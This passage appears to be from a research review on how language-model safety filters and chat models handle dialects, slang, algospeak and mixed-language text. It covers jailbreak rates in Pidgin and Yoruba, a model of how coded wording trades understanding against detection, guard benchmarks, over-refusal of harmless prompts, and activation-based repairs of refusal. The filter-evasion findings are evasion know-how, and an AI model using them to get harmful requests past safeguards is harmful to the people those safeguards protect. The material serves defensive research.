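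The gap also depends on the kind of harm. In both English and Pidgin, the models refused 52% of requests for dangerous or illegal instructions and gave harmful answers to 27%. The difference must come from the other categories, hate, political manipulation and stereotypes. Attacks in Pidgin succeeded most often for stereotypes, at 44%. The annotators counted even overly positive generalizations about an ethnic group as harmful.

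In Yoruba, average attack success was 19%, lower than in English, but the models refused only about 10% of the prompts. Most of the models apparently did not understand the language. The comprehension scores should be read with care, however. GPT-4o mini scored higher in Yoruba than in English, though it is unlikely to understand Yoruba better. It refused 47% of the English prompts, which accounts for nearly all of its English answers scored as not understood, so the annotators probably counted its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts but scored 98% for comprehension in English.

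### Distance, comprehension and the system under test

A dialect close to the standard seems to have little effect on safety filters. Kim and colleagues' embedding model gave harmful requests in Indian English a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, and none of the three filters' block rates changed by more than three points on them. Dialects further from the standard can change block rates more, in either direction. The harmless requests in Chicano and Jamaican English were the furthest from standard English, and NSFW-T blocked 28 points more of the Chicano English requests and 8 points fewer of the Jamaican English ones.

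Better comprehension can also either increase or reduce harmful answers. In Yoruba, poor comprehension seems to have kept attack success low on several models. In Pidgin, the models that understood more gave fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.76, although the correlation is based on six models and the same uneven comprehension scores. Gemini, which understood all three languages well, gave no more harmful answers in Pidgin or Yoruba than in English.

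Filters and chat models can react to the same dialect in opposite ways. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to respond to 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, refusals fell almost to zero. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but the openings don't ask for harmful help, so many of the refusals that disappeared were probably unnecessary. The answers were also more negative, especially on politics and religion. The study used only one wording of the instruction for each dialect, and both wordings included a plea for help that the standard instruction lacked, so dialect may not be the whole cause.

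Other chat models show little difference in refusal rates between dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate people's traits from their tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English, while two other models refused almost none. A service that puts a filter like NSFW-T in front of a chat model may therefore block dialect speakers' prompts that the model would have answered.

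## Slang, euphemism and words coined to avoid moderation

Slang and coded words can appear in text with standard language, script and grammar, where only a word's meaning is unusual. In "My phone battery unalived itself on the train", every letter is ordinary, so re-tokenizing the sentence or replacing look-alike characters would not help. A filter has to match "unalived itself" to "died", using either a stored definition or the context.

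Slang is informal vocabulary that a group shares, and it doesn't have to hide anything. A euphemism is a milder expression for an unpleasant or taboo subject, such as "passed away". In-group code has a meaning that insiders recognize and outsiders miss, as when gay men in mid-twentieth-century America called themselves "friends of Dorothy". Algospeak is wording that people choose so that moderation software won't recognize the topic. TikTok users popularized "unalive" for "kill" or "die", and "seggs" for "sex". These categories overlap, and a word can move from one to another as it spreads.

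### Being understood and escaping detection

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define algospeak as a way of writing in which people deliberately change the form of a message so that readers can still recover its meaning but automated moderation is less likely to detect it.

Let d be the number of changed words, U(d) the share of readers who understand the message, and D(d) the chance that a filter detects it. Someone spreading banned material wants the value of d that makes U(d) × (1 − D(d)) as large as possible. The researchers expect both U and D to fall along an S-shaped curve:

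U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − m)))

Here m is the point at which half of readers still understand, and k is how steeply understanding falls. m is higher for readers who share more background knowledge. D has the same form, with its own k and m.

To estimate these curves, the team wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered one to five important words in each, using seven methods. Seven language models each acted as the filter, judging whether a sentence contained misinformation, and as the reader, trying to reconstruct the original words. The table shows how many words had to be changed before Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below 50% on each task.

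| Kind of change | Detection falls below half | Understanding falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | 1.7 words | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Emoji | more than 5 | 2.7 |
| Abbreviation | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Respelling as another known word | 3.3 | more than 5 |
| Respelling as an unknown word | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling by sound | more than 5 | more than 5 |

All seven models lost the meaning of messages after 0.5 to 1.2 code words, before they stopped detecting most of the misinformation at 1.7 to 3.7. In the fitted curves for GPT-4o mini, one code word gives an understanding rate (U) of about 0.30 and a detection rate (D) of about 0.93. If understanding and detection are independent, only about 2% of messages would be both understood and missed (0.30 × 0.07). With five words respelled as other known words, U is about 0.47 and D about 0.25, which gives 35%.

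Coded language has limited use for reaching the public, because people who don't know the code can't follow it. This is less of a problem for a small group that agrees on its code in advance. It may also be less of a problem when someone writes to a chatbot, since only the model has to interpret the message. A capable model behind a less capable guard could correctly interpret a request that the guard misses, but a capable model can also serve as the guard.

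When words were respelled as other known words, Claude could still reconstruct most of them but no longer labelled most of the sentences as misinformation. A model can therefore understand altered text without detecting the misinformation in it. The instructions may partly explain the difference, because Claude was told in the reconstruction task that there was something to decode.

These thresholds are rough. The reader's answer had to be 95% similar to the original word, so a model that understood a code word but answered with a synonym would fail. No people took part as readers. The set had no harmless sentences, so a model that flagged any odd text would score well on detection. Claude may have done something like this with emojis, since it still flagged most sentences after it could no longer decode them.

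### Detection by mechanism

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts indirect expressions by how a reader works out their meaning, regardless of the topic or the writer's motive. Its taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 subtypes, and one expression can belong to several. Two annotators labelled 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, of which 44.8% contained coded language. GPT-5.4 then looked for coded language in the posts, once without a taxonomy in its instructions and once with this one. The table arranges the classes by what the reader mainly relies on to work out the meaning.

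| Reader relies on | Class and mild example | Posts | Found without taxonomy | Found with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Phonetic substitution: "seggs" | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Spelling | Altered letters: "w33d" | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Spelling | Compression: "DV" for domestic violence | 240 | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Spelling | Ciphers and other fixed rules: Pig Latin | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |
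| Word parts | Blends and added endings: "covidiot" | 56 | 51.8% | 82.1% |
| Meaning | Euphemism and vagueness: "passed away" | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Meaning | Metaphor and association: "snow" for cocaine | 45 | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Meaning | Pictures: a leaf emoji for cannabis | 72 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Shared knowledge | Reassigned words: "accountant" for sex worker | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Shared knowledge | Aliases: "the bald billionaire" | 29 | 62.1% | 100% |
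| Shared knowledge | Another language or script: *muerte* for death | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 missed 29% of posts with reassigned words, more than in any other class. A word like "accountant" looks normal, so only context or prior knowledge can reveal the second meaning. Only ten posts in the sample switched language or script, too few to show how well the model detects switching.

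Across all coded posts, the taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 60% to 77%, while false alarms on other posts rose from 6.7% to 10.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 72% to 80%, with false alarms rising from 9.4% to 14.4%. DeepSeek V4 improved from 67% to 73% with no increase in false alarms. The results by class somewhat favour the new taxonomy because annotators used its definitions to assign posts to classes.

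The models were less accurate on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of which used coded language. With the taxonomy, accuracy was 63% for DeepSeek, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Claude, compared with 83% to 84% on the English posts.

These tests measure whether a model detects coded language, not whether it can decode the words or identify harmful posts. For example, flagging "passed away" counts as a success.

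### Slang requests to chat models

Evidence on how chat models answer harmful requests in slang is limited and old. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reworded 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, including slang and technical terms, and tested them on eight models. Slang raised compliance by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o (from 30%) and by 9 for Llama 3 70B (from 35%), but lowered it by 11 for Mistral 7B (from 67%). On average, slang raised compliance by only about one point, while technical terms raised it by 13.5 points and increased it on all eight models.

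Xie and colleagues counted any answer that gave no substantial help as a refusal, so some of Mistral's apparent improvement may come from misunderstood requests. Their test used general slang rather than words coined to avoid moderation, and it included no harmless requests in slang. Newer models may behave quite differently.

In a more recent study, *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested understanding instead of refusal. They collected 100 expressions that children and young teenagers use online, such as "let him cook", which can be encouragement or mockery. The table gives scores for people and for four language models.

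| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 | 58–68% | 42–56% | 33–42% |

The models did about as well as the adults. The young participants had an advantage, however, because answers counted as correct if they matched interpretations that young people had approved. The models also received each expression by itself and had to list possible dangers. The added context of a real conversation might make the harm easier to recognize.

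### How new words outdate a filter

A list of banned words goes out of date whenever people invent a replacement. It also blocks innocent uses of words with two meanings. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* that "fent" refers only to the drug fentanyl, while "pot" and "speed" have common harmless meanings. A list can therefore include "fent" without blocking many innocent messages, but including "pot" would block too many.

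Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, measured how poorly word lists identify opioid slang that has other meanings. Of 492 tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, only 6.7% were about opioids, so a list that flags the word would be wrong about 14 times out of 15. For "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, the best list had an F1 score of 0.009. If it flagged every tweet containing the word, over 99% of its flags were wrong. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.54 and 0.86 on the same tweets.

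To imitate slang too new to be in any training data, the team took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others and replaced the ambiguous word in each with the name of a Pokémon character. On average, the models recognized 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Models can therefore use context to infer the meaning of a word they have never seen used this way, but not reliably.

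A smaller filter can also learn to use context. Song and colleagues' drug-jargon detector has one part that analyzes the sentence with the suspicious word hidden and another that analyzes the word itself. They trained it on drug forums, starting from 46 unambiguous drug names. On average, it found 4.23 times as many different drug terms as the word-based methods they compared it with. It only has to detect whether a word refers to a drug, not whether the writer is selling one or asking for help.

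It is much less clear how fast a filter that uses context goes out of date. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from a Singaporean collection and found that GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts. New words seem unlikely to explain the decline, since GPT-4o's training data extends to October 2023.

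Most of the fall in F1 probably comes from the mix of posts. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post as not hateful, and its scores imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts were hateful but only 29% of the 2022 posts. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a filter flags, so F1 falls even if the filter works just as well. Combined with these shares, GPT-4o's published scores suggest that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years and that its false alarm rate rose from about 31% to 36%.

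In another experiment, the team replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newer word of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of cases and Perspective API in 2.9%. Without a comparison in which an older synonym replaces the word, it is unclear how many of these changes are due to the newer word being new. Models' rankings on four standard hate-speech benchmarks did not reliably predict their rankings in either experiment.

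Mehta and Giunchiglia found that parents recognized only 31% of expressions less than three months old, but they don't report the same figure for the models. None of these studies tracks a filter's performance as a new word spreads, so they can't show how often a filter needs updating.

### Coded words used in good faith

People also use coded words to discuss suicide, sex or abuse without having their posts removed. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that vulnerable people may write this way to protect themselves, and that detecting a coded word should not lead to automatic enforcement.

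Even a fairly accurate detector can flag many ordinary posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts contained coded language, a detector with the rates GPT-5.4 achieved using the taxonomy would find about 77 of them and wrongly flag about 990 others. Some of the 77 would also be harmless, such as a message about grief or a question about sexual health.

A system that correctly recognizes a sensitive message can also do harm if it can only block the message. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and related policies. Of the 144 defined clearly enough to classify, 104 describe a model's output and 25 a user's intent. None covers a child telling a chatbot that someone is hurting them. A system that treats such a message as prohibited content may suppress it.

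The researchers also wrote five messages imitating how children hint at abuse and sent them to six consumer chatbots. All six recognized the harm and refused when a message described the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. None of the 30 answers included the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists recommend. The messages were indirect but contained no special slang, so the test does not show how much coded words would worsen the problem.

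A chatbot may understand a euphemism and still respond badly. Most of the child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) wanted chatbots to ask about the situation before answering. One warned that young people often understate harm to protect themselves and may leave the conversation if the chatbot calls it "abuse". A chatbot that replaces a young person's euphemism with the blunt word could therefore lose the chance to help.

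## Making mixed-language text for safety tests and training

Researchers can study slang in posts that people have already written, but labelled requests in mixed languages are much scarcer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* uses Hindi-English questions that the researchers made themselves because they could not obtain natural ones. Most safety tests of mixed text start from standard text and convert it, so part of any gap they find may come from the conversion.

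### One sentence, several methods

The table starts from the question "My umbrella broke, so where can I get a cheap one near the market?" The other versions are in Latin letters to make them easier to compare.

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Hindi translation | mera chhata toot gaya, toh bazaar ke paas sasta chhata kahan milega? |
| Word substitution | mera umbrella broke gaya, toh market ke paas cheap chhata where milega? |
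| Equivalence constraint | My umbrella broke, toh bazaar ke paas sasta chhata kahan milega? |
| Hindi as matrix language | mera umbrella toot gaya, toh market ke paas sasta umbrella kahan milega? |
| English as matrix language | My chhata broke, so where can I get a sasta one near the bazaar? |
| Transliteration by rule | merā chātā ṭūṭ gayā, to bāzār ke pās sastā chātā kahā̃ milegā? |
| Hindi as someone might type it | mera chata tut gya to bazar k pas sasta chata kaha milega |

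Word substitution takes little work and can be applied to thousands of prompts. Software translates the whole sentence, matches each word with its counterpart in the translation and replaces some of the original words with their counterparts. *BanglaShield* uses this method for its mixed prompts. The method doesn't check grammar, so it can produce "broke gaya", an English past-tense verb followed by a Hindi helper verb. A bad swap can also remove the word that makes a request harmful, while the prompt keeps its "unsafe" label.

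Grammatical rules prevent some of these errors. Bilinguals tend to switch languages where the two word orders agree, and the equivalence constraint makes this tendency a rule. It allows the switch between the two clauses here. Taken strictly, it rules out "market ke paas" ("near the market"), because Hindi puts "near" after the noun and English puts it before, but Hindi-English speakers use such phrases all the time. The matrix-language approach allows them because the word order is Hindi throughout.

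The Hindi-English questions in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* follow the matrix-language approach. The researchers kept Hindi pronouns, postpositions and conjunctions, and replaced some nouns, verbs and other content words with English words from a bilingual dictionary. This would leave *kahan* ("where") in Hindi but could still produce "broke gaya". Dictionary replacement also ignores context, which determines whether the Hindi word *kal* means "yesterday" or "tomorrow".

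Prompting a language model to produce mixed-language text requires no parser or dictionary. Gupta and colleagues report that defining code-mixing formally in the prompt works better than asking the model to act as a bilingual speaker. Examples can also help. Akinode and colleagues gave their model three examples for each African language, written or spot-checked by native speakers.

A model may refuse to convert the prompts that a safety test most needs. *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of sarcasm, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn English sentences into Hindi-English ones. The model would not process some sentences about politics, body shaming and warfare, so people translated those by hand. If this happened in a safety test, people would translate many of the harmful prompts and a model would translate the harmless ones, so a classifier could separate the two by style.

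Transliteration keeps the words and their order, so the harm label should still apply if readers can recognize the words. Das and colleagues kept variation in spelling when they romanized their prompts, to avoid making the text unnaturally regular.

Native speakers can write the most realistic text, but the work is slow and expensive. They may also disagree about what sounds natural. When two speakers of each language rated Das and colleagues' prompts, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.48 for Bengali to 0.91 for Gujarati. Having speakers correct a machine's draft costs less than having them write from scratch, and it keeps a matching original for comparison.

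### How natural the results look

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to mix English with 12 other languages in 1,000 factual questions, with four kinds of instruction. Native speakers rated samples from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for how well they kept the original meaning, and 11 models answered the questions.

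| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Meaning kept | Models' average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original English) | | | 16.9% |
| Switch words at random | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.5% |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 4.28 | 14.6% |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 4.11 | 14.9% |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 4.01 | 4.45 | 14.4% |

These ratings are averages of the published scores for each language and script. Three of the paper's own averages are slightly lower, including the one for the last row, which is 3.88 instead of 4.01.

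Speakers clearly preferred text that kept the other language's grammar. Models performed worst on this text, but only by half a point compared with the least natural text. Zhou and colleagues kept English grammar when they tested newer models, so their prompts may resemble the text that speakers liked least.

Quality also depends on the language. With the best instruction, Hindi in Devanagari scored 4.93 for naturalness, French 3.22 and Toba Batak (spoken in Indonesia) 2.70. Different people rated each language, so some of the variation may reflect how strict the raters were. But Toba Batak scored only 2.71 for meaning, which is too low to assume that a harmful request would still be harmful after conversion.

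Naturalness scores do not always reflect how people write. The Hindi raters scored romanized text lower (4.54) than Devanagari, although they said that romanized text is dominant in informal messages. Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, which may have lowered its score.

Automatic measures cannot replace such ratings. One common measure, the switch-point fraction, shows how often a sentence switches languages but not whether anyone would write it. It is the number of places where the language changes divided by the number of gaps between words. In the umbrella examples, it is 8/11 (0.73) for the broken word substitution, 6/11 (0.55) for the fluent version with Hindi as the matrix language, and 1/10 (0.10) for the version that switches once between clauses.

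### One request, one label and one split

In a paired design, like *BanglaShield*'s, every request appears in several written forms with the same label. If the romanized prompts came from a different collection, they might also differ in topic, severity or labelling standards.

Pairing also reveals changes that averages hide. On the four-level labelling task in *BanglaShield*, mixing turned 3.6% of Gemma 4's labels from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right, so its accuracy was nearly the same in Bangla script (51.2%) and on mixed text (51.0%). Romanization had a much more one-sided effect on Command A+, turning 12.7% of its labels from right to wrong and 0.7% from wrong to right.

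For training, all forms of a request must also stay in the same split, either training or testing. Otherwise a classifier could learn from a prompt in Bangla script and then be tested on its romanized version. It might score well by recognizing the names or the topic, without having learned to handle new romanized prompts. *BanglaShield* also kept duplicates, parallel translations and rewordings of the same prompt together.

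Researchers still need to report results for each form separately, because a good score on mixed text can hide poor command of the other language. In *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how models route requests rather than how safe they are, one model fine-tuned from an English one scored 96.2% on 156 romanized and mixed requests but 73.6% on requests in native scripts. The English words in mixed requests may have given the model enough clues.

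### Text that is too broken or too clean

Pairing each mixed-language request with its original does not guarantee that the original's label is still correct for the mixed version. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, both in their original form and in faithful mixed versions. If the conversion turns 10 of 100 requests into harmless or meaningless sentences, and the model answers all 10, its refusal rate falls to 85.5%. A test that counts every non-refusal as a failure would report a gap of 9.5 percentage points, although the model is just as safe with mixed-language requests.

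Fluent speakers can prevent this by checking whether each converted prompt still contains the same request. If one form fails the check, researchers should drop that request in every form so that they still compare matching prompts.

Filtering mixed-language text can also introduce errors. To build *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to make mixed versions of general test questions by swapping words between parallel sentences. They removed a text if its measured similarity in meaning to the original was below 0.8, or if GPT-4 Turbo gave it the lowest score for naturalness, coherence or readability. The same model therefore wrote and scored the text.

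Checking the meaning is sensible, but a readability filter can remove the messages most like those of a hurried user. Yang and Chai also dropped texts with a switch-point fraction below 0.1. Switching once between clauses is an ordinary way to mix languages, but the umbrella question that does this would only just pass, and would fail if it were one word longer.

Clean text can make a model look safer than it is in normal use. That may be why GPT-4o refused more of Yoo and colleagues' ten-language prompts when the prompts were made from machine translations, which probably contained less slang than human translations.

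### Whether training needs natural text

Text too unnatural for a fair test may still be useful for training. In *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025) compared eight ways of generating text that mixes Egyptian Arabic and English. They used the text to help a speech recognizer choose likely word sequences, and compared the results with their earlier work on machine translation. Three people rated 150 sentences for naturalness.

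In translation, the methods that produced more natural text also brought larger improvements, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.97 in two settings. In speech recognition, neither correlation (0.19 and −0.56) was statistically significant. Replacing randomly chosen words with their aligned translations reduced the speech recognizer's word error rate on mixed sentences from 34.4% to 32.5%, and the best method, a model trained to translate English into mixed text, reduced it to 32.4%. Replacing words with dictionary translations also helped speech recognition but made translation worse.

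The correlations are based on at most eight methods, which produced different amounts of text. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that the most natural text is always best for training. Refusal training could resemble either task. A model might only need to see harmful words in mixed-language text, or it might need sentences whose meaning is clear.

Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a large amount of mixed-language text, filtering it and training only on the best part. They cite a study in which a small filtered set worked better than the full one. But one of the filters they list removes toxic text, which would delete the harmful examples that safety training needs. Another, perplexity, may favour standard spelling. *A Two-Way Street* warns that existing quality measures are unreliable on mixed text, and reports that no controlled study has related the quality of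 generated text to the later improvement in models.

### Guards for mixed text

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to mix other languages into English prompts and found that this made early guards worse at detecting harm. Training on more languages helps but does not remove the problem. *PolyGuard* (2025) found that its guard, also called PolyGuard, did better than other guards on Yoo and colleagues' ten-language prompts but was still less accurate on mixed text than on English.

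*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) instead translates all text into English before classifying it. One part of the system detects the language, a second translates the text, and a third, with three billion parameters, explains its assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe. If a message contains several languages, the system translates each part separately. The researchers trained the translator on text in 132 languages but describe no training on mixed text.

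The X-Guard paper tested its system on 100 prompts, half of them safe, that combined whole questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate, but its accuracy and F1 scores fit only two possible rates if F1 is averaged over the safe and unsafe labels.

| Guard | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
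|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | Misses 17 of 50 unsafe prompts, flags no safe ones | Misses no unsafe prompts, flags 17 of 50 safe ones |
| Llama Guard 3 | Misses 38 of 50 unsafe prompts, flags no safe ones | Misses no unsafe prompts, flags 38 of 50 safe ones |

For Llama Guard 3, the first possibility seems more likely, because it made the same kind of error on prompts in Bangla script. For X-Guard, it is unclear whether it let through a third of the harmful prompts or blocked a third of the harmless ones.

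The test also provides little evidence about people who switch languages within a sentence, because such a sentence has no separate parts to translate. Translation is another weak point. X-Guard's accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% over all 132 languages, and Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They also note that their translations limit how well the system handles slang.

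The small *BanglaShield* classifier is a clearer example of training on mixed data, but its low false-alarm rate depended heavily on the product reviews in its test set.

### Whether the gains reach other language pairs

The *BanglaShield* results cannot show whether training on one pair of languages helps with another, because English, Hindi and Urdu words appear in both its training and its test prompts. The closest evidence concerns the language of a model's answers rather than their safety. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Olmo 3.1 on 1,079 preference pairs in which the prompt mixed Korean and English and the preferred answer was in the prompt's matrix language. The table shows how often the model then answered new questions in the expected language.

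| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar, Korean words | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean grammar, English words | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English grammar, Chinese words | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese grammar, English words | 97.4% | 95.9% |

The training contained no Chinese-English prompts, yet the model improved by 16.6 points on questions with English grammar and Chinese words. (The paper's text gives the score after training as 48.0%, not 49.1%.) Part of the gain could come from a general shift towards English answers, which would also explain the slight fall in the last row. Any such shift cannot have been very strong, because the model still answered in Chinese for almost all questions with Chinese grammar.

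Guards can also work in languages they weren't trained on, at least when each text uses only one language. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained guards on two to 12 languages and tested them on 20. The guards performed about as well on languages outside their training data as on those in it. Going from two training languages to four improved performance substantially, and adding more helped progressively less.

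Refusals may not transfer as easily. Refusal training in standard Arabic carried over only partly to Arabizi, even though the language was the same. None of these studies trained a model to refuse in one mixed pair and then tested it on another. Such a test would also need harmless requests in the new pair, because a model could learn to refuse anything that looks mixed. The Singlish model refused many harmless prompts when its preference training left such prompts out. The test should also cover each language on its own, because training on mixed text might weaken a model's ability in the separate languages. *A Two-Way Street* found few papers that check for this.

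## Whether models miss the harm or see it and fail to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in mixed or romanized text may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. Because the answer looks the same either way, researchers try to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. They have mostly studied whole prompts translated into one language in its usual script, so the results apply only indirectly to code-switching and romanization.

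The two explanations call for different fixes. If a model does not detect harm in a certain kind of text, it probably needs training on more of that text. If it detects the harm but does not refuse, it may need only a small adjustment that makes refusal easier to trigger, and a few dozen training examples might be enough for that.

### Measuring harmfulness as a direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts tend to fall in different regions, the line from the centre of the harmless region to the centre of the harmful one gives a harmfulness direction.

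Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in its activations. When they pushed activations along the harmfulness direction, models could treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. A model can therefore register harm and still answer.

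Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether this happens in languages with little text online. They averaged the activations of harmful prompts (μH) and of harmless prompts (μN) at the last token, then divided the difference by its length:

v = (μH − μN) / ‖μH − μN‖

A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activation h onto this direction, s = h · v. In an invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands, the average activations for English prompts are (5, 4) for harmful ones and (2, 0) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

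| Prompts | Average activation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 4) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 |
| English, harmless | (2, 0) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2 |
| Other language, harmful | (3, 1.5) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.0 |
| Other language, harmless | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |

If the model refuses when the score is above 3.7, halfway between the English averages, it will answer a typical harmful prompt in the other language, which scores 3.0. But harmful prompts in that language score well above harmless ones, and a threshold of 1.4 would separate them. Adding 3.2 times v to the activation would also make the model refuse the typical harmful prompt. Because v has a length of 1, this raises the score by 3.2, to the English harmful average of 6.2.

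### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues found roughly this pattern in three open models from 2024. They used machine translations of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in 23 languages. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each cell gives the shares of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
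|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% / 1.1% | 78.9% / 1.7% | 43.9% / 9.8% |

The team calculated one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model refused few harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

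The direction also affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations at a middle layer reduced refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but it had to be added more strongly than in high-resource ones.

An AUC above 0.85 doesn't prove that the models recognized harm, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and may also differ in topic or style.

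The refusal rates also need careful interpretation because the judge, GPT-4o mini, counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) separates unclear answers from harmful ones in Somali. When their answers were interpretable, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B refused about 86% of the harmful prompts, and much of their apparent safety gap came from unclear output. Aya 23 8B refused far less often in Somali than in English, but it also complied with fewer of the harmful prompts, 4% compared with 17%.

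### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues then used the scores to control refusal. They trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages, using ten harmfulness directions instead of one. For each low-resource language, they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, refitted the classifier and chose a new threshold. The system leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It adds the main harmfulness direction to the activation if the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes it if not.

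| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Remaining failures that the classifier had labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 50.3% |

The repair brought Gemma close to its refusal rate in high-resource languages, but Llama still answered about half of the harmful prompts. Llama improved only when the repair included examples in the target language. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from 26.6 to 41.5 points with those examples and fell to 19.0 without them.

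The last column shows why one repair may not suit every model. Almost all of Gemma's remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, so a better classifier or threshold could fix them. Most of Qwen's were prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly but Qwen still didn't refuse after the system added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts, yet Qwen didn't refuse 52.1% of all harmful prompts despite the intervention. Some of these answers may have been garbled, since Qwen seems to handle Amharic poorly. Before the repair, it refused harmful Amharic prompts no more often than harmless ones (4.4% against 5.4%).

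A classifier calibrated on one low-resource language sometimes works on others. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 on the language used for calibration and 0.908 on the other five. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

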